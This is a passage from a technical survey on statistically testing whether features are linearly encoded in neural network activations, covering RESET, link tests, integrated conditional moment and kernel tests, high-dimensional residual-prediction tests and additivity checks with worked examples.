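A researcher can avoid the large regression by training the probe on half the data, with any penalty, and testing it on the other half. The test regression then contains only a constant, the prediction s, and its square and cube. This version works for any number of coordinates, but it tests a different null hypothesis, that the average label is a linear function of s. For example, if the activations are (z, z²), with z spread evenly from −1 to 1, the feature z + z² is exactly the sum of the two coordinates. But z² varies less than z, so a ridge penalty shrinks its weight more, and the average value of the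 feature is no longer a linear function of s. With enough data, the test rejects its null hypothesis because the probe is poor, even though a perfect linear probe exists.

### The link test for logistic probes

Many features are yes-or-no properties, for which researchers usually train logistic probes. Such a probe assumes that the log-odds of a "yes" are a weighted sum of the coordinates:

log(p/(1 − p)) = w·h + b.

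Statisticians call the right-hand side the linear predictor, η. The link is the function that connects η to the probability. *Goodness of Link Tests for Generalized Linear Models* (Pregibon, 1980) proposed checking a link by expanding the model and testing whether the expansion improves the fit. In the simplest version, one fits the logistic model, computes η for every example, fits a second logistic model on η and η², and tests whether the coefficient of η² is zero.

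Stata's *linktest* command implements this form. Its manual attributes the test to Daryl Pregibon's 1979 thesis and an older idea of John Tukey's. The 1980 test differs slightly and needs a separate version for each type of model. In the manual's example, a logistic model uses mileage and weight to predict which of 74 cars are foreign. The squared term has a p-value of 0.32, so the test does not detect a problem with the model.

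*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that could be tested this way. The probe predicts whether a sentence is grammatical from the activation at the sentence's last token, and the researchers tuned a squared penalty on its weights using separate data. To test its link, one would compute η for sentences outside the training set, because the probe may separate the two classes perfectly on the training set, as any probe can with few enough examples, leaving no errors for η² to explain. The penalty does less harm here than in the latitude case if it only shrinks η by a constant factor, since the second model can rescale η. If the penalty also changes the direction of the weights, the parabola problem returns.

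An example in Stata's manual also shows that a rejection reveals little about its cause. An ordinary regression of miles per gallon on weight, engine size and foreign origin fails the link test (p = 0.034). It passes if the square of weight is added (p = 0.85), but also if the original variables are used to predict gallons per mile instead (p = 0.51). Similarly, a probe's failure could mean that the network encodes the feature along a curve, or that it linearly encodes a rescaled version of the feature. Choosing between the two requires evidence from outside the test, as it did with "mine" and "yours" in Othello.

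### Curvature that the fitted values miss

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cautions that passing RESET does not confirm a model and means only that the test did not find the errors it targets. It targets curves along the direction of the linear fit. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal coordinates and the feature is

y = x₁ + (x₂² − 1).

The covariance of y with x₁ is 1, and its covariance with x₂ is the average of x₂³ − x₂, which is zero because positive and negative values cancel. The best linear fit is therefore ŷ = x₁, and the residual is x₂² − 1, which is independent of x₁ and so has no correlation with x₁², x₁³ or any higher power. In a large sample, RESET rejects at a rate close to its level, as it would if the relation were linear.

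The linear fit captures x₁, which has variance 1, but misses x₂² − 1, which has variance 2, so it explains only a third of the variance in y. A regression that included x₂² would explain all of it.

RESET also does badly when the linear fit is flat. In the Othello example, the colour of a disc was the product m·t of two coordinates, and the best linear probe for it has weights of zero. In a sample, the estimated weights differ slightly from zero by chance. If m and t are the only coordinates, RESET can still detect the product, because the square of any weighted sum of the two contains the term m·t. But with 500 independent coordinates, the chance weights spread over all of them, and the squared prediction shares on average less than 0.001 per cent of its variance with m·t. Ten thousand positions are far too few to detect so small a share.

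*One axis and two features* describes a trained network where this could happen, a small text classifier that stored two independent features on one direction. The sign of the coordinate encoded the first feature, and its magnitude encoded the second. A linear probe found the first feature but missed the second, which required a second-order boundary. In a layer with many coordinates, RESET on a probe for the second feature would probably fail too, because the fitted value would hardly involve the right direction. If the researcher already knew the direction and used only that coordinate, the squared fitted value would contain the squared coordinate and the test would work.

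A researcher who suspects a particular nonlinearity can add terms for it directly, such as the product m·t or the squares of the leading principal components, and use the same F-test. Omnibus tests are designed to detect departures from linearity in all directions at once.

### Linear codes that fail the test

RESET and the link test examine decoding, so a network can encode a feature linearly and still fail them.

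Suppose half the inputs have a yes-or-no feature and half don't, and that a coordinate u is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 for inputs with the feature, and with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 for the rest. The feature shifts the average activation by 2 along one direction. The log-odds of the feature are the logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities:

(u + 1)²/2 − (u − 1)²/8 − log 2 ≈ 0.375u² + 1.25u − 0.32.

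The squared term remains because the two classes have different spreads. If the spreads were equal, it would cancel and a logistic probe would be exactly right. At u = −5 the log-odds are about 2.8, so a very low value favours the class with the higher average, because that class has more extreme values in both directions. With enough data, a link test rejects the logistic model. But using a single cut-off loses little accuracy. The best one classifies 77.0 per cent of inputs correctly, compared with 77.3 per cent for the best possible rule.

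The link test can also miss unequal spreads. If u has a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, and the spreads differ only in a second, independent coordinate r with mean zero, the log-odds are 2u + 0.375r² − 0.69. The linear predictor then depends only on u, so the link test misses the r² term, as RESET does.

For a numerical feature, the shape of the noise can have the same effect. Let the feature z be standard normal and the activation u = z + e, where e is +2 or −2 with equal probability. The noise e could be a second feature that shares the coordinate with z. The encoding is exactly linear, because raising z by 1 always raises u by 1. The best linear prediction of z is 0.2u, which explains 20 per cent of its variance. But someone who sees u = 3 can infer that e was almost certainly +2 and z about 1. The best possible prediction is

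u − 2·tanh(2u),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. It gives about −0.9 at u = 1, about 0 at u = 2 and about 1 at u = 3, and it explains roughly 73 per cent of the variance. RESET would reject in a sample of reasonable size, because the cube of the fitted value helps to predict z. If the noise were normal, the best prediction would be a straight line and the test would have nothing to find.

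Garg and colleagues study this gap between linear encoding and linear decoding in layers that hold many features. In their analysis, the decoder that needs the fewest coordinates is nonlinear, although the encoding is linear. It finds the combination of feature values with the smallest total size among all those that could have produced the activation.

To test encoding, one can reverse the regression and predict each coordinate from the feature. In the last example, u is a linear function of z plus independent noise, so adding z² and z³ would not improve the fit beyond chance.

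Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, compared the two directions in simulated networks with two known features. At a width of 1,024, linear probes recovered the features almost perfectly whether or not the network had been trained. In the reverse direction, the features explained about 20 per cent of the variance in the activations of untrained networks, 78 per cent after ordinary training, and 99 per cent after training with a strong penalty on large weights.

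These percentages measure how much of a layer the two features account for, not whether the encoding is curved. A layer that encodes thousands of features linearly would also give a low percentage for any two of them. A reverse RESET is more specific because it tests whether the average activation curves as the feature changes.

Even the reverse test can wrongly reject a linear code. Suppose a network encodes latitude and average temperature, each along its own direction. Temperature peaks near the equator, so the average activation follows a bent path from south to north even though both encodings are linear. To avoid this error, the researcher would have to include temperature in the regression. The reverse test can never reject a linear code for a yes-or-no feature, because the feature gives only two average activations and two points always lie on a line. Researchers could refute a linear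 code for such a feature only by testing how it combines with other features.

### Harmless and consequential curvature

RESET rejects linearity whenever it detects a curve, even if the curve doesn't affect what the researcher wants to know. *What No First Stage Can Detect* (Arora, 2026) shows this for instrumental variables, a method that economists use to estimate causal effects. An instrument is a variable that shifts a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. In one of the paper's applications, the treatment is whether a wife has health insurance through her husband, the outcome is her weekly working hours, and the instrument is whether the husband has insurance from his own job. Economists usually control for background variables, such as the husband's income, with linear terms. If the relationship between the instrument and income is curved, the estimated effect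 may be biased, and other economists have recommended RESET as a check for this curvature.

Whether the bias occurs depends on the outcome as well, and a RESET on the instrument does not use the outcome. Arora compared it with a test aimed at the bias itself in 3,000 simulated datasets for each of three designs. At a level of 5 per cent, the rejection rates were:

| Simulated design | Bias | RESET (per cent) | Test aimed at the bias (per cent) |
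|---|---|---|---|
| Curved instrument, curved outcome | yes | 100 | 100 |
| Curved instrument, linear outcome, same effect for everyone | none | 100 | 4.7 |
| Linear instrument | none | 4.5 | 4.1 |

RESET correctly identifies whether the instrument is curved in all three designs. In the second design the curve is harmless, but only the test aimed at the bias shows this. In the insurance data, however, the curve has a large effect on the estimate. With a linear control for income, the husband's insurance appears to lower the wife's working time by 1.9 hours a week, while the corrected estimate is a reduction of 4.5 hours.

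Whether curvature matters for a probe also depends on how the probe is used. In the earlier example, where y = u², RESET rejects linearity, but the linear probe's errors are small and its predictions rank all inputs in the right order. Someone who wants to read off or rank the ratings loses little or nothing. But for someone who wants to change the rating, adding 0.1 to u raises y by 0.03 when u starts at 0.1 and by 0.19 when it starts at 0.9.

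In large samples, the test often rejects linearity over departures too small to matter. With 20,000 examples, 10 original coefficients and two added terms, a 0.1 per cent drop in the residual sum of squares gives a p-value of about 0.00005. Li and colleagues observed the problem with no more than 300 data points. They hid the residual plot of a misspecified regression among 19 plots from correct models and asked people to pick the one that differed most. Conventional tests rejected linearity in 69 per cent of the cases with a curve, while people did so in 32 per cent and never found a curve that the tests had missed. Li and colleagues conclude that conventional tests are too sensitive for checking models, which is fair if a curve too faint to see in a plot is also too small to matter. The steering example needs a stricter standard, which a researcher can set only by deciding how much the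 effect of an edit may vary.

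## Nonparametric and high-dimensional tests of linearity

RESET missed the curve in y = x₁ + (x₂² − 1) because the curve is in x₂ and the fitted values vary only with x₁. Omnibus tests detect a departure from linearity in any direction, given enough data. They work well with a few coordinates, but activations have thousands, and with that many the tests lose most of their power unless the researcher adds an assumption about where the departure lies.

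### The general null hypothesis

Write h for the activation and e = y − (W·h + b) for the residual of a linear prediction. The null hypothesis is that for some W and b the average residual is zero at every activation:

E[e | h] = 0.

Econometricians call this a conditional moment restriction. It allows any amount of noise but no curve at all, however slight.

Two inputs in a sample rarely have the same activation, so one cannot average the residuals at each h. One solution is to average them over nearby activations. Another is to test whether E[e·f(h)] = 0 for every bounded function f, which is equivalent to the restriction. RESET uses two functions, the square and cube of the fitted value. In the example above, the residual is x₂² − 1 and its product with cos(x₂) averages −0.61, so a test using cos(x₂) detects the curve that RESET missed.

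A test that uses a finite list of functions will miss some curves. *A Consistent ICM-based χ² Specification Test* (Jiang and Tsyawo, 2022) therefore separates such tests from nonparametric smoothing tests and integrated conditional moment (ICM) tests, both of which can detect any curve.

### Comparing the line with a local fit

Smoothing tests estimate the average residual around each activation. In 1993 Wolfgang Härdle and Enno Mammen measured the squared distance between a parametric fit, such as a straight line, and a kernel regression, which predicts each value from its neighbours. John Xu Zheng proposed a simpler statistic in 1996. Muandet, Jitkrittum and Kübler (2020), in *Kernel Conditional Moment Test via Maximum Moment Restriction*, write this type of statistic as

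1/(n(n−1)rᵈ) · Σ eᵢeⱼ·K((hᵢ − hⱼ)/r),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different inputs, d is the number of coordinates, K is a bell-shaped function and r is the bandwidth, which sets how close two activations must be to count as neighbours.

If the relation is linear, neighbouring residuals have unrelated signs and their products average zero. If y = u² and u runs from 0 to 1, the residuals of the linear fit are positive at both ends and negative in the middle. Neighbours then tend to share a sign, which makes the sum of their products positive. To detect every possible curve, the researcher has to shrink r as the sample grows.

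### Checking all the weight functions together

Herman Bierens published the first omnibus test of this kind in 1982. His functions f are the waves cos(t·h) and sin(t·h), for every direction and frequency t. In 1990 he used the exponentials exp(t·h) instead. The integrated conditional moment (ICM) test does not pick one t but averages the squared moments over all of them. If the average weights t by a standard normal density, the integral has a closed form, which Tan and Zhu (2019), in *Integrated conditional moment test and beyond*, give as

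ICM = (1/n) · Σ eⱼeₖ·exp(−½‖hⱼ − hₖ‖²),

with the sum over all pairs, including each input paired with itself.

So this test also multiplies residuals and gives more weight to close pairs. The difference is that its bandwidth stays fixed. As a result it can detect some curves that shrink as fast as 1/√n while the sample grows, whereas a smoothing test needs them to shrink more slowly. (How much power an omnibus test has against a particular curve is another matter.)

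Under the null hypothesis, the distribution of the ICM statistic depends on the data, so no table of critical values exists. The usual remedy is the wild bootstrap:

1. Fit the linear regression and keep the fitted values and residuals.
2. Give each input a new label, equal to its fitted value plus its residual times a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The simplest choice is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
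3. Refit the regression to the new labels and recompute the statistic.
4. Repeat this, say, 999 times. The p-value is the share of the 1,000 statistics, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

The new labels are linear in the activations by construction. Each input's error keeps its original size, so the test allows for larger errors for obscure villages than for capitals. If neighbouring towns have correlated errors, the researcher can multiply all the residuals in a region by the same random number.

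Jiang and Tsyawo argue that applied researchers neglect ICM tests partly because the bootstrap is computationally intensive. They propose a version whose test statistic has a standard chi-squared distribution, so it needs no resampling.

### Why more coordinates weaken both tests

In *Model checking for high dimensional generalized linear models based on random projections*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that classic smoothing tests can usually detect only departures from the null model of order 1/√(n·r^(d/2)) or larger, where n is the sample size, r the bandwidth and d the number of coordinates. The effective sample size is therefore n·r^(d/2). With 10,000 inputs and a bandwidth of 0.5, it is about 7,100 for one coordinate, 313 for ten and fewer than 10 for twenty.

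The ICM test fails differently, by giving almost no weight to pairs of different inputs when there are many coordinates. If the d coordinates are independent and standard normal, the average weight of such a pair is 3^(−d/2), which is 0.58 for one coordinate, 0.004 for ten and about one in a trillion for fifty. The statistic then depends almost entirely on the pairs of an input with itself, so it is close to the average squared residual. The wild bootstrap preserves the squared residuals, so it produces practically the same number every time. Tan and Zhu prove that when the number of coordinates grows with the sample, the statistic and its bootstrap copies converge to the same value, whether or not the relation is linear.

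A wider bandwidth prevents the weights from vanishing. Muandet and colleagues set it to the median distance between inputs, a common rule of thumb. In high dimensions, however, almost all pairs are about the same distance apart. With 4,096 independent coordinates, squared distances have a standard deviation of only about 2 per cent of their mean, so nearly every pair gets a weight close to 0.61. The small differences between weights come mostly from terms that are constant or linear in each activation. These terms cancel because least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with every coordinate, so only a tiny quadratic term can reveal a curve.

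The test may work better on real activations than this calculation suggests, because a few directions often account for much of their variance. A researcher can check this by adding an artificial curve to linear labels and counting how often the test detects it.

### Kernel moment tests

The test by Muandet and colleagues uses the largest value of E[e·f(h)] over functions f of limited size in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of functions defined by a similarity measure k. The square of this maximum equals the average of e·e′·k(h, h′) over independent pairs of inputs, so it can be computed without searching over functions. For kernels that depend only on the difference between two activations, they prove that this is Bierens's statistic, with the kernel determining the weight on each t. The kernel version also works on inputs that are not vectors, as long as a suitable similarity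 measure exists.

In simulations with five predictors, the kernel test generally had more power than an ICM test and a smoothing test, especially in small samples. In the regression simulation, however, the true relation and the tested model were both linear and differed only by small random errors in the model's coefficients. The test treats the coefficients as given, so its null hypothesis is that this particular linear function leaves no pattern in the residuals.

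If the probe was trained on other data, the test may therefore reject because a regularization penalty shrank the probe's weights. To test whether some linear function fits, the researcher has to refit the regression on the test data and account for the refitting, as the wild bootstrap does.

### Testing along a few directions

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem of distances by projecting the activations onto a line. If the average residual is zero at every activation, it is also zero at every value of α·h, for any direction α. Conversely, if the null hypothesis is false, then under mild conditions almost every direction shows some departure. One can therefore draw α at random and run a one-dimensional smoothing test on α·h. Its detection rate, 1/√(n·r^(1/2)), does not depend on the number of coordinates.

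That rate is less reassuring than it sounds, because projection also shrinks the departure from linearity. Take y = x₁ + (x₂² − 1) again, with 4,096 independent standard normal coordinates. When α·h = s, the average residual is α₂²·(s² − 1), where α₂ is the second coordinate of α. For a random direction, α₂² is typically about 1/4,096. The quadratic term accounts for all of the residual variance in the full space, but its projection onto a random direction accounts for only about one part in 17 million.

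The simulations by Chen and colleagues look much better than this. One uses 200 examples with 400 coordinates and sets y = z + 2·cos(0.6πz) plus noise, where z is a weighted sum of five of the coordinates. A single random projection rejected linearity in 60 per cent of runs when the coordinates were independent, but in only 6 per cent when neighbouring coordinates were correlated. This is probably because the linear model has no constant term. The cosine raises the average of y by 0.34 in the first case and by 0.04 in the second, and without a constant to absorb it, this shift appears in the residuals along every direction. Probes normally include a constant, so the test would not have this advantage when applied to them.

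Projecting onto the fitted direction worked better in the correlated case, with rejections in 52 per cent of runs. This method is close to a RESET, but the researcher does not have to choose powers. Like RESET, it misses curves in other directions. Chen and colleagues also combine the fitted direction with ten random ones. They found that the combined test rejected true null hypotheses too often when it used many more random directions.

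Tan and Zhu instead use the data to estimate a small set of directions that contains all the information about y, then compute the ICM statistic from distances along those directions and along the fitted direction. The theory requires the cube of the number of coordinates to be small compared with n/log n. The cube is 125,000 for 50 coordinates and 69 billion for 4,096, so the method suits activations only after their dimension has been reduced.

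The estimated directions can also leave out a relevant one. Sliced inverse regression, one of the methods Tan and Zhu list, finds directions along which the average activation changes with the label. In the running example, x₂ averages zero at every value of y, so this method would discard the only direction that contains the curve.

### When linearity cannot be tested

If there are at least as many coordinates as examples, no test of linearity has any power without a further assumption.

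With two coordinates and three examples, a plane passes through any three values. More generally, let m₁, …, mₙ be the true average values of the feature at the n activations in the sample. If n is at most d + 1 and the activations are in general position, some weights W and constant b satisfy W·hᵢ + b = mᵢ for every i. Shah and Bühlmann make this point for linear regression. It also holds for logistic regression, where the linear function only has to match the log-odds.

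This problem is similar to the one Cover's theorem raises about labels, but it is more serious than overfitting because the linear function reproduces the true averages rather than just fitting noisy labels. For these activations, the labels therefore have exactly the same distribution under the curved relation as under the linear one. A test that rejects every linear relation at most 5 per cent of the time will also reject the curved relation at most 5 per cent of the time.

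For a probe with d coordinates, holding out some of the inputs does not help test linearity if there are at most d + 1 inputs in total, because some linear function matches the true average output at every training and test input. If a linear probe with 4,096 coordinates trains on 2,000 inputs and fails on 1,000 new ones, the relation may be curved, or the probe may have had too little data to find the right weights.

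The best solution is to collect more examples. This is easy for parts of speech, since any text provides thousands of labelled words. It is harder for features of countries or chemical elements, because there are few countries and elements. Using the same country in a hundred sentences gives a hundred activations, but far less than a hundred times the information from one sentence.

The alternative is to consider only some linear functions, usually sparse ones, in which only a few weights differ from zero. Five nonzero weights cannot match 2,000 arbitrary averages, so the data can show that a sparse linear model is wrong.

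### Predicting what the probe leaves over

*Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models* builds a test on this assumption, the generalised residual prediction (GRP) test. It covers logistic regression, the model behind most linear probes for yes-or-no features. The idea is that if a sparse linear probe has captured everything, no method should be able to predict its residuals. For a logistic probe the steps are:

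1. Split the inputs at random into halves A and B. Fit a logistic probe with a lasso penalty to each half.
2. In half A, subtract the predicted probabilities from the labels. Train a flexible method, such as a random forest (an average over many decision trees), to predict these residuals from the activations.
3. Apply the forest to the activations in half B. Regress its predictions on the coordinates, again with a lasso-type penalty, and keep only what this regression fails to explain. Scale the result to a vector w of length 1.
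4. In half B, divide each residual of the probe by its estimated standard deviation to get Rᵢ, and compute T = Σ wᵢRᵢ.

If the sparse logistic model is correct, T is approximately standard normal, so the test requires no bootstrap and rejects the model at the 0.05 level when T exceeds 1.64.

The split matters because a forest partly fits the noise in its training data. The noise in half B is new, so this overfitting does not raise T. For the same reason, the choice of flexible method hardly affects the test's level, although it strongly affects its power.

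Step 3 solves the problem that made RESET invalid for penalised probes, whose residuals still contain some linear signal. It makes w almost uncorrelated with every coordinate, so the leftover linear signal nearly cancels. The remaining bias is of the order s·log(d)/√n, where s is the number of non-zero weights, and it has to be close to zero. With 10,000 inputs in half B and 4,096 coordinates, s would have to be well below 12, ignoring constants.

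### How often the test rejects

The paper tested the method on simulated data with 500 coordinates and 800 examples, so that each half had fewer examples than coordinates. Five coordinates affected the log-odds linearly. The departure was σ times either the product of two coordinates or half the square of one. As a benchmark, the same test ran on the five relevant coordinates alone. The ranges cover three degrees of correlation between coordinates:

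| Departure | GRP test rejects (per cent) | Benchmark rejects (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 6 | 2 to 5 |
| Easier one, σ = 0.5 | 12 to 18 | 18 to 52 |
| Easier one, σ = 1 | 52 to 86 | 76 to 99 |
| Harder one, σ = 1 | 14 to 34 | 38 to 70 |
| Harder one, σ = 2 | 86 to 100 | 100 |

The test's level appears about right, though each setting had only 50 runs. The paper calls the loss of power against the benchmark relatively small. That is fair for large departures, but for the one that was harder to detect, at σ = 1, the rejection rate fell from 68 to 16 per cent when the coordinates were weakly correlated.

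A second simulation generated data resembling the activity of 500 genes in smokers with suspected lung cancer. The test rejected linearity in 5 per cent of datasets when the true relationship was linear, 77 per cent when it included squared terms and 81 per cent when it included product terms. These departures from linearity were large. Their standard deviation was 3 on the log-odds scale, and a shift of that size moves a probability from 50 to 95 per cent.

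### The earlier test, and an exact version

Shah and Bühlmann's test came first and works without splitting the data. It fits a lasso regression, scales the residuals to length 1 and measures how well a random forest predicts them. It then generates new labels from the fitted linear model plus normal noise and repeats the whole analysis on them, 249 times in the main experiments, to find out how well a forest would do by chance. With 100 examples, 500 coordinates and 12 non-zero weights, the false alarm rate never clearly exceeded the chosen level. Power was reasonable in many of the artificial designs but poor on real gene data. The method covers only linear regression, because the argument that justifies the simulated labels does not carry over to logistic models.

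For numerical features with more examples than coordinates, a simpler version of the test may be more useful. If the relation is linear, the residuals from ordinary least squares are the noise minus its own linear fit on the coordinates. If the noise is also normal with constant variance, the distribution of these residuals, scaled to length 1, doesn't depend on the true weights or the amount of noise. A researcher can therefore simulate it exactly by drawing normal noise, regressing it on the activations and scaling the residuals. Comparing the flexible method's results on the real and simulated residuals gives a valid p-value for any method, including the MLPs that researchers compare with linear probes, even if it overfits badly.

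Shah and Bühlmann applied this version to data on 442 diabetes patients with ten predictors. The standard F-test for all the squares and products of the predictors together gave a p-value of about 0.10. A test that used the lasso to fit the residuals with a few of these squares and products gave a p-value below 0.01, even after correcting for the 100 penalty strengths tried.

### Sparse weights and dense directions

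The high-dimensional tests assume that only a few coordinates matter. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a feature has a direction, but that direction need not line up with individual coordinates. If a feature's probe puts similar weight on all 4,096 coordinates, s is 4,096 and the theory behind the GRP test does not apply. A rejection could then mean that the relation is curved, or that it is linear but dense. Shah and Bühlmann state that their null hypothesis is a sparse linear model and that their tests check whether the lasso estimates the signal well.

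The tests can also miss a curve that depends on many coordinates. In another simulation by Chen and colleagues, with 2,000 examples and 3,000 independent coordinates, the outcome contained 0.4·v², where v was an evenly weighted sum of 25 coordinates. The curve made up about 24 per cent of the variance left by the best possible linear fit. The GRP test rejected linearity in 5.8 per cent of runs and Shah and Bühlmann's test in 5.4 per cent, hardly more than the significance level. A decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time, but only 4 per cent of the variance of v² comes from squares of single coordinates, and the rest is spread over 300 products of pairs. When neighbouring coordinates were correlated, the rejection rates rose to 87 and 38 per cent, but the correlation also made the variance of v² about eight times larger.

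A forest would detect the curve easily if the activations were rotated to make v one of the coordinates. A rotation does not change which functions are linear, and it preserves least-squares fits and distances between activations, so it does not affect RESET, the ICM test or a kernel test based on distance. But it does change which weights are zero and where a tree can split, so the result of the GRP test depends on a choice of coordinates that is irrelevant to the claim being tested.

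One way to choose the coordinates is to train a probe on separate data and use its direction as the first coordinate. If the probe were exactly right, the linear part would then need only one weight. If its direction is slightly off, the correction is small but usually spread over all the other coordinates, so sparsity holds only approximately. Another way is to replace the activations with the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are sparse by design. But these features are typically nonlinear in the activations, so a linear function of them is generally not linear in the activations, and the test would address a different claim.

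A researcher who does not want to assume sparsity can keep only the leading principal components, computed without the labels. With 200 components and 5,000 examples, RESET, the wild bootstrap and the exact residual test can all be used again. The null hypothesis is now that the feature's average is linear in the remaining components, which can be false even when the average is linear in the full activations. In the earlier example, where the activations are (z, z²) and the feature is their sum, the first principal component is z, because z² varies less, so a researcher who keeps only that component will find a clear curve.

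The test can also make the opposite error and miss a real curve that lies in the dropped components. Repeating the test with, say, 50, 200 and 800 components helps guard against both errors. If a rejection disappears as components are added, it may have come from the projection, or the larger regression may have too little power to detect a real curve. Running the same sequence on labels with an artificial curve helps distinguish these explanations.

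## Testing additivity and the shape of a feature

Most of the tests so far examine decoding. The reverse RESET instead examines encoding by regressing the activation on the feature. How much it can reveal depends on how many values the feature takes.

### Two values always fit a line

A yes-or-no feature always passes the reverse test, because two averages always lie on a line. If z is 1 for questions and 0 for other sentences, and m₁ and m₀ are the average activations of the two groups, the average activation at z is

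m₀ + z·(m₁ − m₀),

whether the network is trained or has random weights. Researchers often use m₁ − m₀ for steering, but the vector exists for any yes-or-no feature, so finding it is not evidence of a linear code.

The formula can hold even when no linear probe can decode the feature. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for every statement and −1 or 1, equally often, for questions. Both averages are 0, so the formula holds with a slope of zero, even though the square of the coordinate identifies every question.

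With three values the test can fail. If a feature is 0 for cold, 1 for mild and 2 for hot weather, a linear code needs equal steps between the averages:

m₀ − 2m₁ + m₂ = 0.

If nothing justifies the equal spacing of 0, 1 and 2, the claim is only that the three averages lie on one line.

Estimated averages never satisfy this equation exactly, and in high dimensions the errors add up. With 4,096 coordinates of variance 1 and 100 inputs per value, the left side has an expected squared length of 6 × 4,096/100, or about 246, even if the code is perfectly linear. The wild bootstrap can provide a suitable null distribution if the researcher draws one random sign for each input and multiplies that input's whole residual vector by it.

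### Additivity in a two-by-two table

A yes-or-no feature can still be tested in combination with another one. Take gender and number, with the words "king", "queen", "kings" and "queens". If the network adds one vector for female and another for plural, three of the words determine the fourth:

h(queens) = h(kings) + h(queen) − h(king).

Under additivity, the four activations form a parallelogram, as in the word arithmetic that Mikolov and colleagues reported. Statisticians call the difference between the actual fourth activation and the predicted one the interaction. Suppose "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0) and "kings" at (0, 1). Additivity predicts (2, 1) for "queens". If "queens" is actually at (2, 2), the interaction is (0, 1), because making the word plural moves the activation twice as far from "queen" as from "king".

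A defender of linear encoding could make the fit exact again by calling "female plural" a third feature with its own direction, so the researcher must choose the list of features in advance. The claim is then a strong one. With ten yes-or-no features, for example, an additive code must reproduce the averages for all 1,024 combinations using 11 vectors.

The choice of features matters here, as it did for probes. In the Othello network, one coordinate was 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". That coordinate is a pure interaction in a table of disc colour against whose turn it is, but the interaction disappears if "mine" or "yours" replaces disc colour in the table.

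With several sentences in each cell of the table, the variation within cells shows how large an interaction to expect by chance. In 1949 John Tukey published a test for tables with only one value per cell. It first fits the additive model, in which the value in row i and column j is μ + αᵢ + βⱼ, then adds the term λ·αᵢ·βⱼ and tests whether λ is zero. The added term uses one degree of freedom, which leaves (r − 1)(c − 1) − 1 for estimating the noise in a table with r rows and c columns. A two-by-two table leaves none, so the test needs a larger table.

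Tukey's test is closely related to RESET, because adding the squared fitted value to the regression is the same as adding Tukey's term. The square of μ + αᵢ + βⱼ contains 2αᵢβⱼ, and the additive model already covers the other terms, since none of them depends on both the row and the column. In a three-by-three table with the value i·j in each cell, the additive model leaves residuals of (i − 2)(j − 2), and Tukey's term removes them. Like RESET, the test misses the interaction between disc colour and turn, because the row and column effects on the "mine" coordinate are zero and so the product αᵢβⱼ is zero too.

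Activations have many coordinates, so a researcher would have to apply the test to one chosen direction or correct for running it on many.

### Predicting combinations the model has not seen

If a code is additive, adding concept vectors should also predict the activations of new combinations. Guo and colleagues tested this on 2,458 sentences from dialogues with a virtual assistant. Each sentence expresses three or four of 47 concepts, such as "location" or "genre", and the sentences cover 90 combinations. For each combination, they averaged the sentence embeddings, estimated one vector per concept from the other 89 combinations, and added up the vectors for the combination's concepts. They then measured the cosine similarity between this prediction and the actual average, and how often the correct combination was among the five nearest to the prediction.

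The null distribution came from shuffling the pairing of sentences and concepts 100 times. In the three main models, the real pairings did better than the shuffled ones (p < 0.01).

The size of the cosine is hard to interpret, because in many models all embeddings point in similar directions. For vectors of length 1, one minus the cosine is half the squared distance. The fourth column below uses this to work out how much of the shuffled model's error the real concepts remove:

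| Embeddings | Cosine, real | Cosine, shuffled | Error removed (per cent) | Correct in top five (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, layer 0 | 0.889 | 0.781 | 49 | 59 |
| SBERT, layer 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 66 | 62 |
| SBERT, final layer | 0.776 | 0.487 | 56 | 59 |
| OpenAI embedding model | 0.775 | 0.494 | 56 | 57 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.936 | 0.815 | 65 | 52 |
| BERT, untrained | 0.988 | 0.988 | 2 | 44 |
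| BERT, 20,000 steps | 0.879 | 0.772 | 47 | 55 |
| BERT, 2 million steps | 0.954 | 0.909 | 49 | 48 |

Judging additivity by the share of error removed changes some of the paper's conclusions. Guo and colleagues report an abrupt drop in additivity at the last layer of SBERT, a small model for sentence embeddings. The cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78 there, but the share of error removed falls only from 66 to 56 per cent. They also describe Llama's advantage over shuffled pairings as less substantial, although Llama removes the largest share of error of the three main models. They conclude that additivity increases steadily as BERT trains, but the share of error removed hardly changes after the first 20,000 steps.

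The untrained BERT's concept vectors remove almost no error, yet they find the correct combination 44 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing. Part of this retrieval score probably doesn't depend on training, because sentences about the same concepts share words, and even a random network preserves some information about the words in its input.

Guo and colleagues also measured linear association by canonical correlation, which finds the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of coordinates that correlate most strongly. They left out Llama because its embeddings are too large. With 4,096 coordinates and only 2,458 sentences, the correlation would generally be perfect for any labels.

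Results for other data varied. For users of a film-rating system, grouped by gender and age, the additive predictions had a cosine of 0.97 with the true averages. For 278 words made of a root and several suffixes, such as "weightily", the cosine was only 0.44, but the error of 39.85 was still lower than in every shuffle, where it was at least 43.91.

These are all baseline tests, so they can support partial additivity but do not test whether the remaining error comes from an interaction. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it could also come from concepts missing from the list.

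### Separating the interaction from noise

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measure the interaction itself. They take words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb, and average each word's activations within each class. They then split the average for word i in class c into four parts:

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c).

The vector α(i) is what word i has in common across classes, β(c) is what class c has in common across words, and γ(i, c) is the interaction. If the network represents "verb" by adding the same direction to every word, γ is zero.

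Noise makes the estimated γ longer, just as it keeps the three weather averages from lining up exactly. Houghton and colleagues avoid this by splitting the sentences into two halves, estimating γ in each and taking the dot product of the two estimates. The errors in the two halves are independent, so on average they add nothing to the dot product. They repeat the split 200 times to get an interval and report an interaction if the interval excludes zero.

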